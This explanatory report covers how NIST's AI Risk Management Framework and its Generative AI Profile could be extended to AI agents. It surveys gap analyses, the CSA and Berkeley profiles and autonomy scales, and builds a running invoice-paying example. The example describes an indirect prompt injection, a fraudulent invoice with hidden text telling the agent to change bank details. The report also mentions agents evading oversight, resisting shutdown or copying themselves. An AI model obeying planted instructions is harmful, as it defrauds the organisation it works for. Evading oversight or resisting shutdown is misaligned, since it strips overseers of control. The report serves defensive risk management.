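# Extending NIST AI risk management profiles to AI agents

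## The NIST framework, its generative AI profile and AI agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tools and standards, including standards for artificial intelligence. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF), a general guide to managing harm from AI systems. In July 2024 it added a companion for generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other content. Many organisations have since begun to use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software. In early 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposed extensions of NIST's guidance to agents.

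The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write a voluntary AI risk management framework, as the AI governance company Holistic AI recounts in *NIST AI RMF Core*. An organisation may ignore the framework or apply only parts of it. In the central chapter, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST expects some users to "select from among the categories and subcategories" and others to apply them all, and it adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". NIST's statements that policies "are in place" describe results that an organisation might aim for, though the present tense makes much of the text read like a set of rules.

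### The four functions

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function has categories, which are split into subcategories with numbers such as Map 3.5. Each of the 72 subcategories states an outcome but does not prescribe how to achieve it.

Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, lines of responsibility, staff training and dealings with suppliers. Govern 3.2, for example, calls for policies that set out "roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight of AI systems". "Human-AI configuration" is NIST's term for how a person and an AI system work together. A person might approve every output, or the system might run alone while someone reviews a sample of its outputs.

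Under Map, an organisation establishes the context of a particular system: its purpose, its users, the people it may affect and the outside components it contains. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system. Under Map 3.5, "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the policies the organisation wrote under Govern.

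The Measure function covers testing before release and at regular intervals afterwards. Under Measure 2.4, organisations monitor "the functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components" while the system is in live use. In Measure 1.1, NIST recommends that organisations record the risks they will not or cannot measure.

In the Manage function, an organisation ranks the risks it has found, assigns money and people to them, and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also plans for incidents. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or results do not fit their intended use.

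NIST applies Govern to every stage of an organisation's risk management, and the other three functions to particular systems at particular stages. Most users would set up Govern first, then move to Map and on to Measure or Manage, repeating the work as the system and its surroundings change. The subcategories quoted above show how the functions connect. A company names the person who oversees a system (Govern 3.2), writes down how that oversight will work (Map 3.5), monitors the system in use (Measure 2.4) and keeps a way to switch it off (Manage 2.4).

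NIST is revising the framework. A notice above the online text of the Core reads "A revised version is in progress", without a date, so the numbering that other groups now build on could change. The name has stayed the same so far. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

The wording of the topic page's title comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" (AI), so recent NIST documents refer to "SI systems" and "SI agents", while earlier documents keep their text. The order does not change which technologies federal law covers, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

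### Profiles

A general framework has to suit both a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's fraud filter, so it gives little detail about either. NIST addresses this with profiles. It defines a profile as "an implementation of the AI RMF functions, categories, and subcategories" for one setting, application or technology. Other bodies can also write profiles, and NIST points to one from the State Department on AI and human rights on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page (2025). NIST has also published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST calls a profile cross-sectoral when it covers a technology or activity common to many industries, as its generative AI profile does.

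A profile adds guidance to the framework's subcategories without changing them. For instance, Govern 1.6 recommends that an organisation keep an inventory of its AI systems but doesn't specify what each entry should contain. NIST's generative AI profile adds three suggested actions: including generative systems in the inventory, defining any exemptions for those embedded in other software, and recording certain items in each entry, such as the origin of the data, known faults, the people responsible for oversight, and the underlying model and its version. The third action is coded GV-1.6-003, which stands for Govern, subcategory 1.6, action 3. A profile for agents could add an action under Govern 1.6 recommending that organisations record the software each agent can operate.

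### The Generative AI Profile

NIST wrote this companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), under an executive order from President Biden, with advice from a public working group. Its first part defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk, in NIST's wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
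| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence, commonly known as hallucination |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Easier production of material that threatens people, incites violence or recommends self-harm or crime |
| Data Privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data, including the re-identification of anonymous people |
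| Environmental Impacts | Damage from the heavy use of computing resources in training and running models |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI Configuration | People who rely on a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it |
| Information Integrity | Cheaper production and spread of false or misleading material |
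| Information Security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Outside data, models or software whose origin and quality a user cannot trace |

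NIST limited the list to risks for which it saw empirical evidence in mid-2024. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems but allowed for later updates.

The second part contains more than 200 suggested actions, according to *NIST / AI 600-1 GenAI Profile*, a summary by the software vendor LatticeFlow AI. One of the shortest is GV-3.2-005, under the subcategory on roles and oversight. Its full text is "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks from GAI [generative AI] systems". Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack or misuse a system, how they might do it, and what damage could result. NIST tags the action with two of the twelve risks, "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Information Security", and assigns it to the people who design AI systems. The action doesn't specify a method or a standard for a good threat model.

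Other actions are more specific, such as GV-1.3-002, in which NIST suggests minimum performance thresholds that reviewers would check before approving a deployment. Developers and deployers will not need the same actions, and NIST leaves each organisation to work out which apply to it.

The generative AI profile's coverage is also uneven by design. The working group focused on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and who altered it), and NIST wrote actions only for the subcategories related to those topics. Govern 2.3, which makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, has no actions.

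### What an AI agent is

The AI RMF does not define agents separately, as Osmond and Jego point out in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of how eleven regulatory and policy texts treat such systems. Agents fall under the framework's general definition of an AI system, which covers machines that generate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". In October 2026, NIST published a more specific definition in incident guidance issued with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that can "interact with an environment, receive information, and autonomously execute actions" in pursuit of a specified goal. It adds that an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model its tools.

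The difference from a chatbot lies in a loop. In the simplest chatbot, a question goes into the model, an answer comes out, and the process ends. An agent's scaffolding runs the model again and again:

1. A person sets a goal.
2. The model produces a plan, or at least a next step.
3. The model issues a tool call, a request to outside software such as a search, a database change or a payment.
4. The scaffolding passes the request to that software and adds the result to the model's input.
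5. The model runs again with the result in view and produces a new plan.

The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, meets a limit or is told to stop. Osmond and Jego define an agent by this structure rather than by the power of its model. In their account, a leading model that only writes text has no agency, but a smaller, older one has a great deal once it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. Similarly, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, warns in guidance for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

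Definitions still differ on borderline cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. Osmond and Jego object that a single model with tools and a goal already qualifies, and the American definition supports them by treating multiple agents as optional. Their own definition, assembled from the documentation of six developers, includes "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", but a company can start or stop requiring approval for every action without changing the software. It is simpler to call any system an AI agent if a model in it plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, in pursuit of a goal, and to consider separately how much approval it needs.

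### An agent that pays invoices

An accounts-payable agent, which handles the bills a company owes, might read invoices from an email inbox, check them against purchase orders, update the ledger and schedule payments of up to $5,000. For example, a supplier sends an invoice for $3,200. The agent retrieves the email, extracts the order number and makes a tool call to the purchasing system, which returns an order for $2,900. Because the figures do not match, the model produces a new plan and searches the inbox for an explanation. It finds a message in which a manager accepted a $300 delivery charge, so the agent enters the invoice in the ledger and schedules the payment. The model generated the inbox search in response to the mismatch; no programmer had written it into the software as a fixed step.

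The company might divide this work between a main agent, which deals with the ledger and the bank, and a sub-agent, which matches invoices to orders. A sub-agent is an agent to which another agent hands part of a task. NIST, NSA and CISA include such arrangements in their definition, along with the software that coordinates the sub-agents.

Memory is information that the scaffolding stores and later puts back into the model's input. It lets the agent use something from an earlier step or from last month, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills delivery separately. The underlying model doesn't need to change. But a wrong note can affect every later invoice from that supplier.

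Outsiders can also manipulate the accounts-payable agent through its inbox. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in an AI system's input to make it behave in ways its operator did not intend. NIST distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the text into the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants it in material the system is likely to retrieve. The agent is exposed mainly to the indirect form. A fraudster could email an invoice containing an instruction, perhaps in white type on a white page, to replace a supplier's bank details with new ones. The model receives both the company's instructions and the fraudster's as text, and it may act on either. According to NIST, security researchers had shown by July 2024 that indirect injection can steal proprietary data or run malicious code remotely. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue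 of attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and defences against them, with public comments open until 18 December.

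## What the generative AI guidance leaves out, and who has proposed to extend it

NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI already warns about prompt injection, one serious danger of running an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) argues that much else is missing. Its draft Agentic Profile, released in March 2026, lists four gaps in the AI RMF: autonomy tiers, tool risks, runtime monitoring (while a system is working), and delegation. It lists four more in the Generative AI Profile: the profile's focus on content, and missing guidance on the consequences of actions, planning over several steps, and the security of the control plane (the software that configures and directs an agent).

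CSA also uses the list to argue for its own document, so it is worth checking against NIST's text. Some of the eight gaps are real omissions. On other subjects, NIST's guidance is general, and agents need more detail.

### Gaps in the AI RMF

An autonomy tier, or autonomy level, is a rank for how far an agent may act without human approval. NIST has no such ranks in the AI RMF. In Map 2.1, it asks organisations to define the tasks a system will support and the methods it uses, but its examples are types of technology ("classifiers, generative models, recommenders"). An invoice agent that drafts payments for a clerk and one that sends the payments itself would get the same label, because both run on a generative model.

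NIST comes closest to a scale of autonomy in Govern 3.2, on the roles of people and AI systems, and Map 2.2, on how people may use and oversee a system's output. Neither provides a scale, though a company could write its own under either one. The Generative AI Profile doesn't provide one either. It suggests factors for sorting generative systems into risk tiers, such as possible malicious use, dependencies on other IT systems and unreliable decision-making, but it doesn't include how much the system may do without asking.

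The gap is narrower for tools. NIST treats outside software mainly as something an organisation buys or borrows. Under Map 4.1, organisations trace the technical and legal risks of a system's components, and under Manage 3.1 they keep monitoring what they get from third parties. A company following these would check whether its payment software is reliable and properly licensed. If an agent uses that software, the company also needs to ask what the agent can do with it, because a payment system that works perfectly will still send $5,000 to a fraudster if the agent requests it. Map 4.2, which covers internal risk controls for a system's components, is broad enough to include limits on tool calls, but NIST doesn't suggest including them.

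CSA's criticism about runtime monitoring is the weakest of the four. Measure 2.4 already calls for monitoring a system's behaviour in live use. Under Measure 2.6, NIST expects safety metrics to reflect "real-time monitoring, and response times for AI system failures". Manage 4.1 adds monitoring plans that include ways to appeal or override the system's decisions. NIST doesn't specify what a company should record about an agent, such as each tool call and its result, or how quickly someone must react when the agent acts within seconds, but it leaves out that level of detail for every kind of AI system.

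Delegation is the clearest omission. NIST asks organisations in Govern 2.1 to make responsibilities clear to "individuals and teams", and Govern 3.2 covers the division of work between people and AI systems. None of the 72 subcategories covers an AI system that passes authority to another AI system. If the accounts-payable agent hands invoice matching to a sub-agent, the AI RMF has no guidance on whether the sub-agent should inherit access to the bank account, or on how to trace a payment back through the delegation chain (the path of authority from a person to the agent to the sub-agent).

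### Gaps in the Generative AI Profile

NIST describes the activities in the AI RMF as "already applicable" to generative AI, so a subject missing from the profile may still appear in the AI RMF itself, as monitoring does.

NIST's generative AI guidance focuses on the content that systems produce. NIST took its definition of generative AI from President Biden's executive order, which describes models that imitate their input data "in order to generate derived synthetic content". The guidance covers content risks such as confabulation, hateful material, disinformation, copied works and abusive images. Still, NIST knew in 2024 that generative systems were acquiring tools. In its discussion of chemical and biological weapons, it recommends monitoring the systems' "connection or access to relevant data and tools". In action GV-4.2-003, it suggests that organisations include third-party plugins,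 which connect a model to outside services, when they document a system's impacts.

CSA has a stronger case on the consequences of actions. In most of NIST's risk descriptions, harm depends on what a person does with the system's output. Confabulation, for example, becomes dangerous "when users believe false content" and act on it or spread it. NIST's example is a doctor who reads a false summary of a patient's records and chooses the wrong treatment. The doctor has a chance to notice the mistake, but if the accounts-payable agent confabulates a purchase order, it can pay the invoice before anyone sees the false number.

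NIST describes direct harm caused by an attacker in its account of prompt injection, which mentions damage to "interconnected systems". It doesn't extend this reasoning to an agent that takes a harmful action by mistake, with no attacker involved.

Planning gets even less attention. None of the twelve risk descriptions deals with a system that plans and carries out a series of steps. The closest they come is a remark that language models sometimes give logical steps towards an answer "even when the answer itself is incorrect". NIST worries that a plausible explanation will mislead the reader. An agent also acts on its steps, so an error in one step carries over into the next.

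The guidance only partly covers an agent's control plane. NIST's definition of the information security risk lists training data, code and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) as the assets an attacker might compromise. An agent has others, including its list of permitted tools, its login credentials and the software that assigns work to sub-agents. An attacker could raise the accounts-payable agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $500,000 without touching the model. NIST allows for new points of attack only in general terms, writing that conventional cybersecurity practices "may need to adapt or evolve". Ordinary IT security already protects settings and passwords, but a company would have to work out for itself which of those protections matter most for an agent.

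### A study of sixteen frameworks

Reading NIST's text in this way shows where a subject is missing but not how NIST compares with other bodies. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure this for security threats. They work with Crew Scaler, an organisation that was applying for non-profit status, and they wrote the study as a response to a NIST request for information. They proceeded in four steps:

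1. They compiled a technical description of systems made up of several agents, in 86 chapters.
2. They prompted a generative AI model to look for threats to each part of such a system and to explain how each one differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates.
3. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI carried out a first review, and the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.
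4. They organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories and scored sixteen frameworks on every item.

One item concerns approval screens that hide an action's risk. For example, an agent asks a person to approve an action with the harmless-sounding label "Update customer record", and the person approves it without seeing that it directly changes a live database.

On a three-point scale, a framework scored 1 on an item for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. Its overall coverage is the share of the 193 items on which it scored at least 2.

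| Framework | Coverage |
|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, from a software security foundation | 65.3% |
| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit, US Department of Defense | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for generative AI agents | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | 52.8% |
| Multilayer framework of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
| NIST AI RMF, together with NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | 48.7% |
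| Google's approach to secure AI agents | 44.0% |
| AI Accountability Framework, US Government Accountability Office | 40.9% |
| Responsible AI Guidelines, US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% |

The Generative AI Profile falls in the lower tier, somewhere between the last two rows. Nguyen and colleagues find that it partly covers prompt injection, poisoned data and insecure suppliers, but has no controls for checking the integrity of an agent's memory, verifying trust between agents or building a system for runtime monitoring. In their view, NIST tells organisations to identify these risks and assign responsibility for them, but leaves the engineering to others.

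Nguyen and colleagues scored the AI RMF jointly with NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so the 48.7% covers both documents. Together they earned a moderate score on 84 of the 94 items behind that figure and the top score on the other ten. The researchers attribute the strongest coverage to the taxonomy. The AI RMF alone offers mostly indirect coverage.

The method also puts NIST at a disadvantage, because the researchers designed their prompts to exclude threats that NIST's publications already address. They therefore tested NIST largely on subjects it had left out, and a different list of threats could have produced a much higher score. The model that drafted the list may also have included threats that matter little in practice. Five of the items are not covered by any framework, even indirectly. Three of those concern two particular planning algorithms, and another is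 a catch-all for "other" risks of trust between agents. A general framework for managing AI risk has no obvious reason to deal with either.

The number of items in each category also affects the totals. Non-determinism (a model's tendency to behave differently from one run to the next), data leakage and the exploitation of trust between agents have 34 items each, together more than half of the 193. These three categories also have the lowest average scores across all frameworks, at 1.231, 1.340 and 1.369. If the researchers had split those subjects into fewer items, every framework that does poorly on them would have scored higher overall.

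Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This can't be right, because one framework covers 65.3% of all items and so must cover a majority in at least one category. They may have meant the paper's later finding that no category's average score is high enough to suggest useful coverage by most frameworks.

The ranking is more useful for choosing a supplement. OWASP's material had the highest average for threats that arise during system design. The Defense Department's toolkit had the highest average for threats during development and, by a very small margin, during operation. Both contain the kind of technical measures that NIST leaves to the reader, so a company that already follows the AI RMF could use them to fill in the details.

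### The Eticas mapping

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports no match between the Generative AI Profile and any risk in its "Agentic AI" category. Eticas audits AI systems for clients, and the taxonomy categorizes the risks it looks for. The company's auditors compared the taxonomy by hand with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. They rated each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or related, then recorded each category's best match with each framework.

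For Agentic AI, they found a close match in five of the 18:

- AIUC-1, a standard that includes controls for agents
- CSA's draft Agentic Profile
- OWASP's list of the ten main risks of agentic applications
- IBM's AI Risk Atlas
- AIR 2024, an academic list of risks drawn from government rules and company policies

The AI RMF and the EU's AI Act had only weaker matches, and the other eleven frameworks, including the Generative AI Profile, had none. By contrast, eleven frameworks, including both NIST documents, had a close match for the category "Security and Misuse".

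Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the lack of agent coverage to timing, since regulators and standards bodies take years to agree on a text, while agents came into commercial use within about eighteen months. They write that every framework that directly covers agents dates from 2025 or later. AIR 2024 is an exception, which they rate as a close match in their own results but omit from that discussion. The pattern still holds for laws and official standards.

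This method is coarser than scoring 193 items because one close match is enough for the top rating. A framework that covers a single agent risk ranks as high as one that covers them all. The auditors also compared other frameworks with a taxonomy they created themselves, and they describe the mappings as tentative.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about the Generative AI Profile comes mostly from how they sort the risks. Nguyen and colleagues gave NIST partial credit for its treatment of prompt injection, data poisoning and suppliers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also credit the profile for its treatment of attacks such as data poisoning, but they count these under Security and Misuse. They reserve the Agentic AI category for systems that plan, use tools, act over many steps and interact with other agents. NIST's 2024 text offers companies some guidance on attacks against their agents,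 but much less on what those agents might do when nobody is attacking them.

### The Berkeley profile

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. The profile is 67 pages long, according to PPC Land (2026), a digital advertising trade publication. Its guidance is voluntary, although PPC Land often uses the word "mandates" to describe it.

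The Berkeley profile gives a different reason from CSA's for needing a new profile. It says that many existing frameworks focus on the model, an approach it considers largely applicable to agents but possibly insufficient, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools, its environment and the other agents it communicates with. For example, a company could test a model thoroughly and still miss the danger of connecting it to a payment system.

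The profile follows the AI RMF's four functions and adds guidance under the existing subcategories. According to PPC Land, it recommends selecting methods and metrics for the risks "enumerated during mapping", which is nearly the wording of NIST's Measure 1.1. PPC Land's description of monitoring after deployment also closely follows Manage 4.1. A company that already organises its work by NIST's subcategories can therefore add the agent guidance to what it has.

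This structure makes guidance harder to find on subjects that have no NIST subcategory. Delegation between agents is one of them, so guidance on it has to go under headings that NIST wrote for something else, such as policies on human oversight or third-party risk. A reader who wants everything on delegation would have to look in several places.

The Berkeley paper covers seven categories of risk by PPC Land's count, including discrimination, misinformation, privacy and security, misuse by criminals, and people's tendency to rely too much on a system that seems human. Its longest guidance on reducing risk concerns loss of control, where an agent might evade oversight, resist shutdown or copy itself to other computers. NIST left speculative risks out of the Generative AI Profile, so the Berkeley paper extends the range of risks covered as well as the range of technology.

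They address four groups. Model developers should build in defences that account for autonomy. Vendors should assess the security of their products and be open about the risks of automated workflows. Companies that buy agents should include safeguards for them in contracts and ask suppliers to disclose how autonomous the product is. End users should set clear objectives and read approval requests before accepting them.

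The authors acknowledge limits to their advice. Researchers define and classify agents inconsistently, which makes it hard to write recommendations that work across organisations. Methods for measuring some of the most serious risks, such as deception by a model, are immature. The authors also expect agents to take more resources to manage than general-purpose AI, and they warn that competition may lead some companies to spend too little on managing them.

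### The Cloud Security Alliance draft

CSA's Agentic Profile instead adds new items to NIST's framework, with the prefix "AG-", and links them to existing subcategories in a table. This gives a subject such as delegation its own entry, where readers can find it. But the AG- numbers exist only in CSA's document, so a company that reports its work by NIST's numbers has to rely on the table to connect the two.

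The table is not reliable enough for that. CSA's labels for at least six subcategories do not match what NIST wrote under those numbers.

| Subcategory | What NIST asks for |
|---|---|
| Map 2.1 | A definition of the system's tasks and the methods it uses for them |
| Map 2.3 | Records on scientific integrity and testing, including how the organisation selected its data |
| Map 3.1 | An examination of the system's potential benefits |
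| Manage 2.2 | Ways to sustain the value of systems already in use |
| Manage 3.1 | Regular monitoring of risks and benefits from third-party resources |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans after deployment, covering user feedback, override, incident response and retirement |

The errors could cause trouble in an audit, though they don't make CSA's controls worse as security advice. A company might file its evidence for a control on agents under Map 3.1 because CSA's table points there. An auditor who looked up Map 3.1 in the AI RMF would expect that evidence to cover the system's benefits. Anyone using the draft should first check each number against NIST's text.

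The draft is also narrower than the Berkeley profile, judging by the Eticas mapping. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched it to only two of their eight published categories, Agentic AI and Security and Misuse, and found nothing in it that matched their categories for bias, privacy or transparency. This is consistent with the association's specialism in cloud security. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recommend the draft to auditors as one of three possible supplements when the EU's AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, only partly covers an agent.

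A company could use both proposals, taking security controls from CSA and a broader view of harm from Berkeley, but it would have to reconcile the proposals' structures.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

Neither of these profiles comes from NIST. NIST's own programme on agents began on 17 February 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative has three pillars. The first is to support industry in developing standards for agents and to promote US leadership in international standards bodies. The second is to encourage open-source protocols, the shared technical rules by which agents communicate with other software and with one another. The third is to research the security and identity of agents.

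NIST presents the initiative mainly as a way to encourage adoption. It notes that agents can already work for hours without supervision, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods. It warns that without confidence in their reliability and without common ways to connect them, the market could fragment and fewer people would use them. Another aim stated in the announcement is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

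A profile helps an organisation decide who should approve an agent's payments and what to do when something goes wrong, while a technical standard might specify how the agent proves its identity to the bank. The two depend on each other, since a company can't enforce a rule about which agents may pay invoices if its systems can't tell one agent from another.

By the launch, NIST's CAISI had already issued a request for information on the security of AI agents, with responses due by 9 March. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had also published a concept paper on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation, with comments due by 2 April. CAISI planned listening sessions from April on barriers to using AI in particular sectors.

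In its announcement, NIST promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" over the following months, without naming them. CSA reports that NIST planned an AI Agent Interoperability Profile for late 2026, but the announcement doesn't mention any profile for agents, so CSA is the only source for the plan so far. NIST has since issued agent documents including October's joint incident guidance and November's draft catalogue of attacks.

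CISA and the NSA released guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, in April 2026, and Singapore has a governance framework for agentic AI. Neither is a profile of the AI RMF, so a company that wants to use them with NIST's framework has to work out for itself how they correspond.

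## Classifying agents by autonomy and by what their tools can do

The Berkeley profile and the CSA draft both recommend classifying an agent before choosing controls for it, because the class determines how much oversight the agent needs. A tool that suggests ledger codes to a clerk doesn't need round-the-clock monitoring, and paying for it would leave a company less to spend on overseeing an agent that sends money. Classifying an agent one level too low could leave it without emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions, which the Berkeley profile recommends for agents in the top two of its six levels, according to PPC Land.

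A successful risk framework for agents "begins with explicit constraints on autonomy", according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue that an organisation cannot sustain in-depth, custom assessments of every agent (Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency). Classifying agents lets the organisation reserve close scrutiny for those that need it.

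### Three autonomy scales

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, CSA's chief executive, Jim Reavis (2026), offered his own six-level scale for discussion, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. He published it two months before CSA's draft profile came out. The draft has four tiers, each with its own duties, so a "Level 3" in Reavis's post is not necessarily a "Tier 3" in the draft.

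*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, instead ranks agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | Berkeley profile, as PPC Land describes it | Reavis, with the approval he suggests for deployment | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy; a person has direct control | The AI informs; people perform every action | No equivalent |
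| 1 | Intermediate | A person approves each action; the business owner signs off | Operator: the user plans and leads, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Intermediate | A person approves a plan, then the agent carries it out; a manager and the security team sign off | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Intermediate | The agent decides within set limits and refers other cases to a person; a review board signs off | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's views |
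| 4 | High autonomy, with extra oversight | The agent acts across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies; executives sign off | Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Full autonomy, with extra oversight; users observe | The agent sets its own goals; Reavis considers this unsuitable for businesses today | Observer: the user can read logs and switch the agent off |

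Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with a single agent, keeping its model, tools and request the same throughout. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At Level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, asks for comments and checks its references with the user. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report. Because the agent's ability is the same at every level, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision.

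The accounts-payable agent's level depends on the scale. Suppose it pays matching invoices of up to $5,000 on its own and refers anything larger to a clerk. This is Level 3 on Reavis's scale, which includes the almost identical example of an AI that approves expenses up to $1,000 and escalates the rest. It is closer to Level 4 on the Knight Institute scale, since the agent contacts the clerk only when it needs a signature or can't continue. Berkeley's description of its top level, with users as observers, matches the Knight Institute's. If the levels below also match, the agent would be at Berkeley's L4 and would get the extra oversight. A company that copied the number 3 from Reavis's scale would omit that oversight.

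The two ratings differ more if the clerk has to approve every payment. Reavis would put the payments at Level 1, because a person authorises each one. Feng and colleagues could still call the clerk an approver, at Level 4, because the agent does all the planning and stops only for consent. Reavis ranks by who authorises an action, while Feng and colleagues rank by how much the user takes part in the work. A contract that limits a supplier to "Level 3 agents" therefore has to specify the scale.

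An autonomy level can describe either what an agent is able to do or what its owner allows it to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates the two separately, with capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. An agent's permission level cannot exceed its capability level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work at ExxonMobil, which built its responsible AI framework on the AI RMF. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete a repair by itself (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It can act (C3), but ExxonMobil restricts it to advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

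Zheng and colleagues assess each system as a whole. In the data-repair system, each sub-agent is only C3 on its own, but the system reaches C4 because a supervising agent chains them together to find a gap, diagnose the cause and fix it. A company that checked the sub-agents one at a time would have underestimated the system.

Checking that an agent operates at its stated level is harder. In the web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose a test that starts with no user involvement. If the agent reaches a set success rate alone, it counts as Level 5. If it fails, a user begins to approve and reject its actions, then to give advice, and so on down the scale until the agent succeeds. The test could mislead when an agent never asks permission but makes many mistakes. Such an agent would need a lot of help to pass, so it could receive a low autonomy level and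 still act alone in real use.

### CSA's tool inventory

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares agents on five dimensions, including autonomy and how an agent interacts with its environment. That interaction depends heavily on the agent's tools. Reavis makes the same point about risk, arguing that Level 3 autonomy is much safer over easily reversed actions than over financial transactions.

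In its draft profile, CSA covers this with an inventory of an agent's tools, numbered AG-MP.1. It has four dimensions: consequence scope, reversibility, credentials, and the risk of tools in combination. For the accounts-payable agent, the first three might look like this:

| Tool | Consequence scope | Reversibility | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email inbox, read only | Exposure of suppliers' correspondence | Nobody can recall leaked information | Access to the accounts mailbox |
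| Purchasing system, search only | Exposure of order details | Nobody can recall leaked information | A read-only account |
| Ledger | Errors in the company's books and reports | Staff can correct an entry if they notice it | Permission to add and change entries |
| Payment system | Loss of money to an outside party | Staff can cancel a payment before it goes out; recovery afterwards is uncertain | Authority to pay from the company's account |

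Consequence scope is how far the harm from a tool call could spread. A limit of $5,000 per payment keeps the scope of one call small, but an agent can make a hundred calls in an afternoon, so the entry for the payment system should also include a limit on the daily total.

Reversibility depends on the setting as much as on the tool. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes to a version-controlled project are easy to undo, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. Delaying an action can also make it easier to reverse. If the company has the accounts-payable agent schedule every payment for the following day, staff have a day to cancel a bad one, which makes the tool safer without changing what it does.

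The credentials column can show limits that the agent's access doesn't enforce. The agent's instructions may limit payments to $5,000, but its login to the payment system might also allow it to add new payees or raise the limit. Under the principle of least privilege, the company would give it a login that can do neither. Passing that login to a sub-agent is a matter of delegated authority.

The fourth dimension doesn't fit in a row of the table because it concerns combinations of tools. An agent with access only to the inbox could accept a fraudulent invoice as genuine, but it couldn't send any money. If it instead had access only to the payment system and worked from a list of approved invoices, it could pay the wrong amount, but a stranger couldn't easily influence it. An agent with both tools lets anyone who can email the company try to trigger a payment.

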